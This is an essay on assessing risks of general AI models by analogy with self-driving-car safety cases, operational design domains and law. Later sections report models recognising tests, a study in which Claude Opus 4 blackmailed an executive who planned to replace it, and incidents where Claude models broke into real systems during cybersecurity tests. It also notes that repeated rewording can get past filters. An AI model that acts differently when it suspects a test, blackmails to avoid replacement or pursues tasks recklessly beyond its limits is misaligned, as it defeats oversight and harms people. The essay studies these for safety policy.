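*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes giving general AI systems an ODD. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks while its uses are unlimited. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not "vehicles" in general, and Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which would be described under five headings.

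Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue.

| Khlaaf's heading | Limit for this use |
|---|---|
| Application | Discharge letters for adults on general wards |
| Users | Ward doctors, who must check and sign each letter |
| Vector (how data enter and leave) | Typed hospital notes in, draft letter out, no internet access |
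| Protected characteristics | Separate error counts by age, sex, disability and first language |
| Assets | Patient records stay on the hospital's computers |

With these limits, most of the methods for cars also work here. The hospital can count a specific harm, such as leaving a drug off the letter. If pharmacists check 600 drafts and find no omissions, the rate is probably below 0.5%. They can also check 600 letters by junior doctors for comparison. The hospital can switch the tool off.

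The headings are also useful for finding questions to ask. One of Khlaaf's sample hazards is a skin-cancer classifier that misses disease on darker skin because its training data underrepresented those patients. Nolla could have the same problem. If ten of its first 100 patients have dark skin and all ten prescriptions are correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%.

Khlaaf's paper does not cover the likelihood of each hazard, so the method identifies dangers without estimating how often they will occur. The boundary of permitted use is also less definite than one drawn on a road map. A tired doctor might paste a patient's notes into a tool meant for writing letters and ask what dose to give. The hospital can forbid this, but the software that checks whether a request is about a letter will probably be another learned model.

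A deliberate attempt to cross the boundary is harder to stop than an accidental crossing, such as when it starts to rain, because a person can keep trying. Suppose a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each forbidden request. Someone who rewords the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through.

Even a perfect assessment of the discharge tool would justify approving only that tool, not the model it runs on. The same model could also be answering medical questions from the public in another app.

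### What open-ended use does to each step

| Step | Self-driving car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Set a target | Serious crashes per million miles | No agreed harm to count |
| Limit the use | Roads, speeds, weather, hours | Topics and purposes, which a user can disguise |
| Test | Many situations within one task | A sample from an unlimited range of requests |
| Argue that it is safe | One version in a named area | One version in uses the developer may not know about |
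| Monitor | Crash reports, police, cameras on buses | Mainly the company's logs, and none for private copies |
| Stop | An order to one operator | Works for a hosted model but not for copied weights |

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem with testing is fundamental, because a test predicts future safety only if a causal theory connects the two, as physics does for crash tests, and deep learning has no such theory.

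Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a test in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses whenever it detects that word gets a perfect score, but later answers a dangerous request that doesn't contain it. A larger test makes such coincidences less likely, but Stanovsky and colleagues say that no test, however large, can guarantee future behaviour.

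Like London and Danks's argument about cars, this argument goes too far where future use will resemble past use. Random sampling can support a conclusion about discharge letters without a theory of how the network works. The argument is much stronger for a public chatbot, where next month's requests may look nothing like last month's and some users are looking for failures the testers missed.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures for other uses. Human approval helps only if the human is paying attention and knows more than the machine. When a Waymo vehicle encountered a school bus in Austin, the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

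Waymo can repair its whole fleet because it owns every car. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has similar control, since it can change or withdraw the model for everyone. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run them privately and retrain them to remove safeguards. A later order to the developer does not affect those copies. A safety decision about published weights therefore has to be right before release, when regulators have the least evidence about how people actually use the model.

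Harm is also hard to count. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice and they delay seeing a doctor, no police officer files a report, and the person may never connect the harm to the advice. There is also no single human benchmark. For medical advice, it might be a nurse, a search engine or a worried relative, depending on what the person would otherwise have consulted.

For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even one event is too many, and a record with no such events is weak evidence of safety. Three billion harmless conversations would put the rate of these events below one in a billion if conversations were independent and next year's users were like this year's, but one determined person can make both assumptions false.

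### Models that recognise a test

A language model can pick up from the wording of a task that it is probably a test, and respond differently.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured the first part in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

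In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of email at an invented company, where it could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They instructed the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that this was a test.

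The researchers did not assign those conclusions at random, so something else in the runs may explain part of the gap. The scenario was also contrived to leave the model few other options. But the effect on a test result could be large. If a model recognised 90% of its test runs as tests and behaved as these figures suggest, testers would record blackmail in about 11% of runs, while the rate in runs it believed were real would be five times as high.

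Access to a model's internals allows regulators to check, in a way that outside testing cannot, whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an artificial situation. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal activity associated with this recognition. When they suppressed that activity, misaligned behaviour increased in some tests. A regulator could ask for such an experiment without being able to interpret the rest of the network. It could also compare test results with samples of real use, which a model is less likely to treat as artificial.

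### When the simulation was real

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of the opposite mistake, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases of their own models entering companies' systems.

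In driving rules, the simulated network would be called the ODD. The boundary the testers set around it had a gap, and crossing it triggered no fallback. The Waymo in San Antonio had failed in much the same way when it detected deep water and drove in. In both cases, the software received signs of danger but continued its task.

A written instruction to the model is a poor boundary because it depends on the system it is supposed to contain. A separate control that blocks outside connections, and an alarm that goes off if one opens, do not depend on the model's judgement. Testers can check both before they start.

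### Conditional rules in law and company policy

General AI law already contains conditional rules, though the conditions are cruder than visibility or rainfall. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameter count by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments just exceeds the threshold.

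The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

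A regulator can check from records how much computation went into training a model, without understanding the model itself. But the amount of computation doesn't measure what the model can do, so a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, the Act instead starts from the system's "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use, which is close to Khlaaf's idea. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses.

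California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

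The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The companies' frameworks define these by what a model can do. For instance, if a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company may not release it without stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a 95% upper limit does for crashes, although Anthropic was judging its own evidence.

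OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes closer to the methods used for cars. OpenAI now prepares safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. California's DMV can refuse a car company's proposed ODD, but SB 53 doesn't let any state agency refuse a model on the grounds that its developer set the threshold too high.
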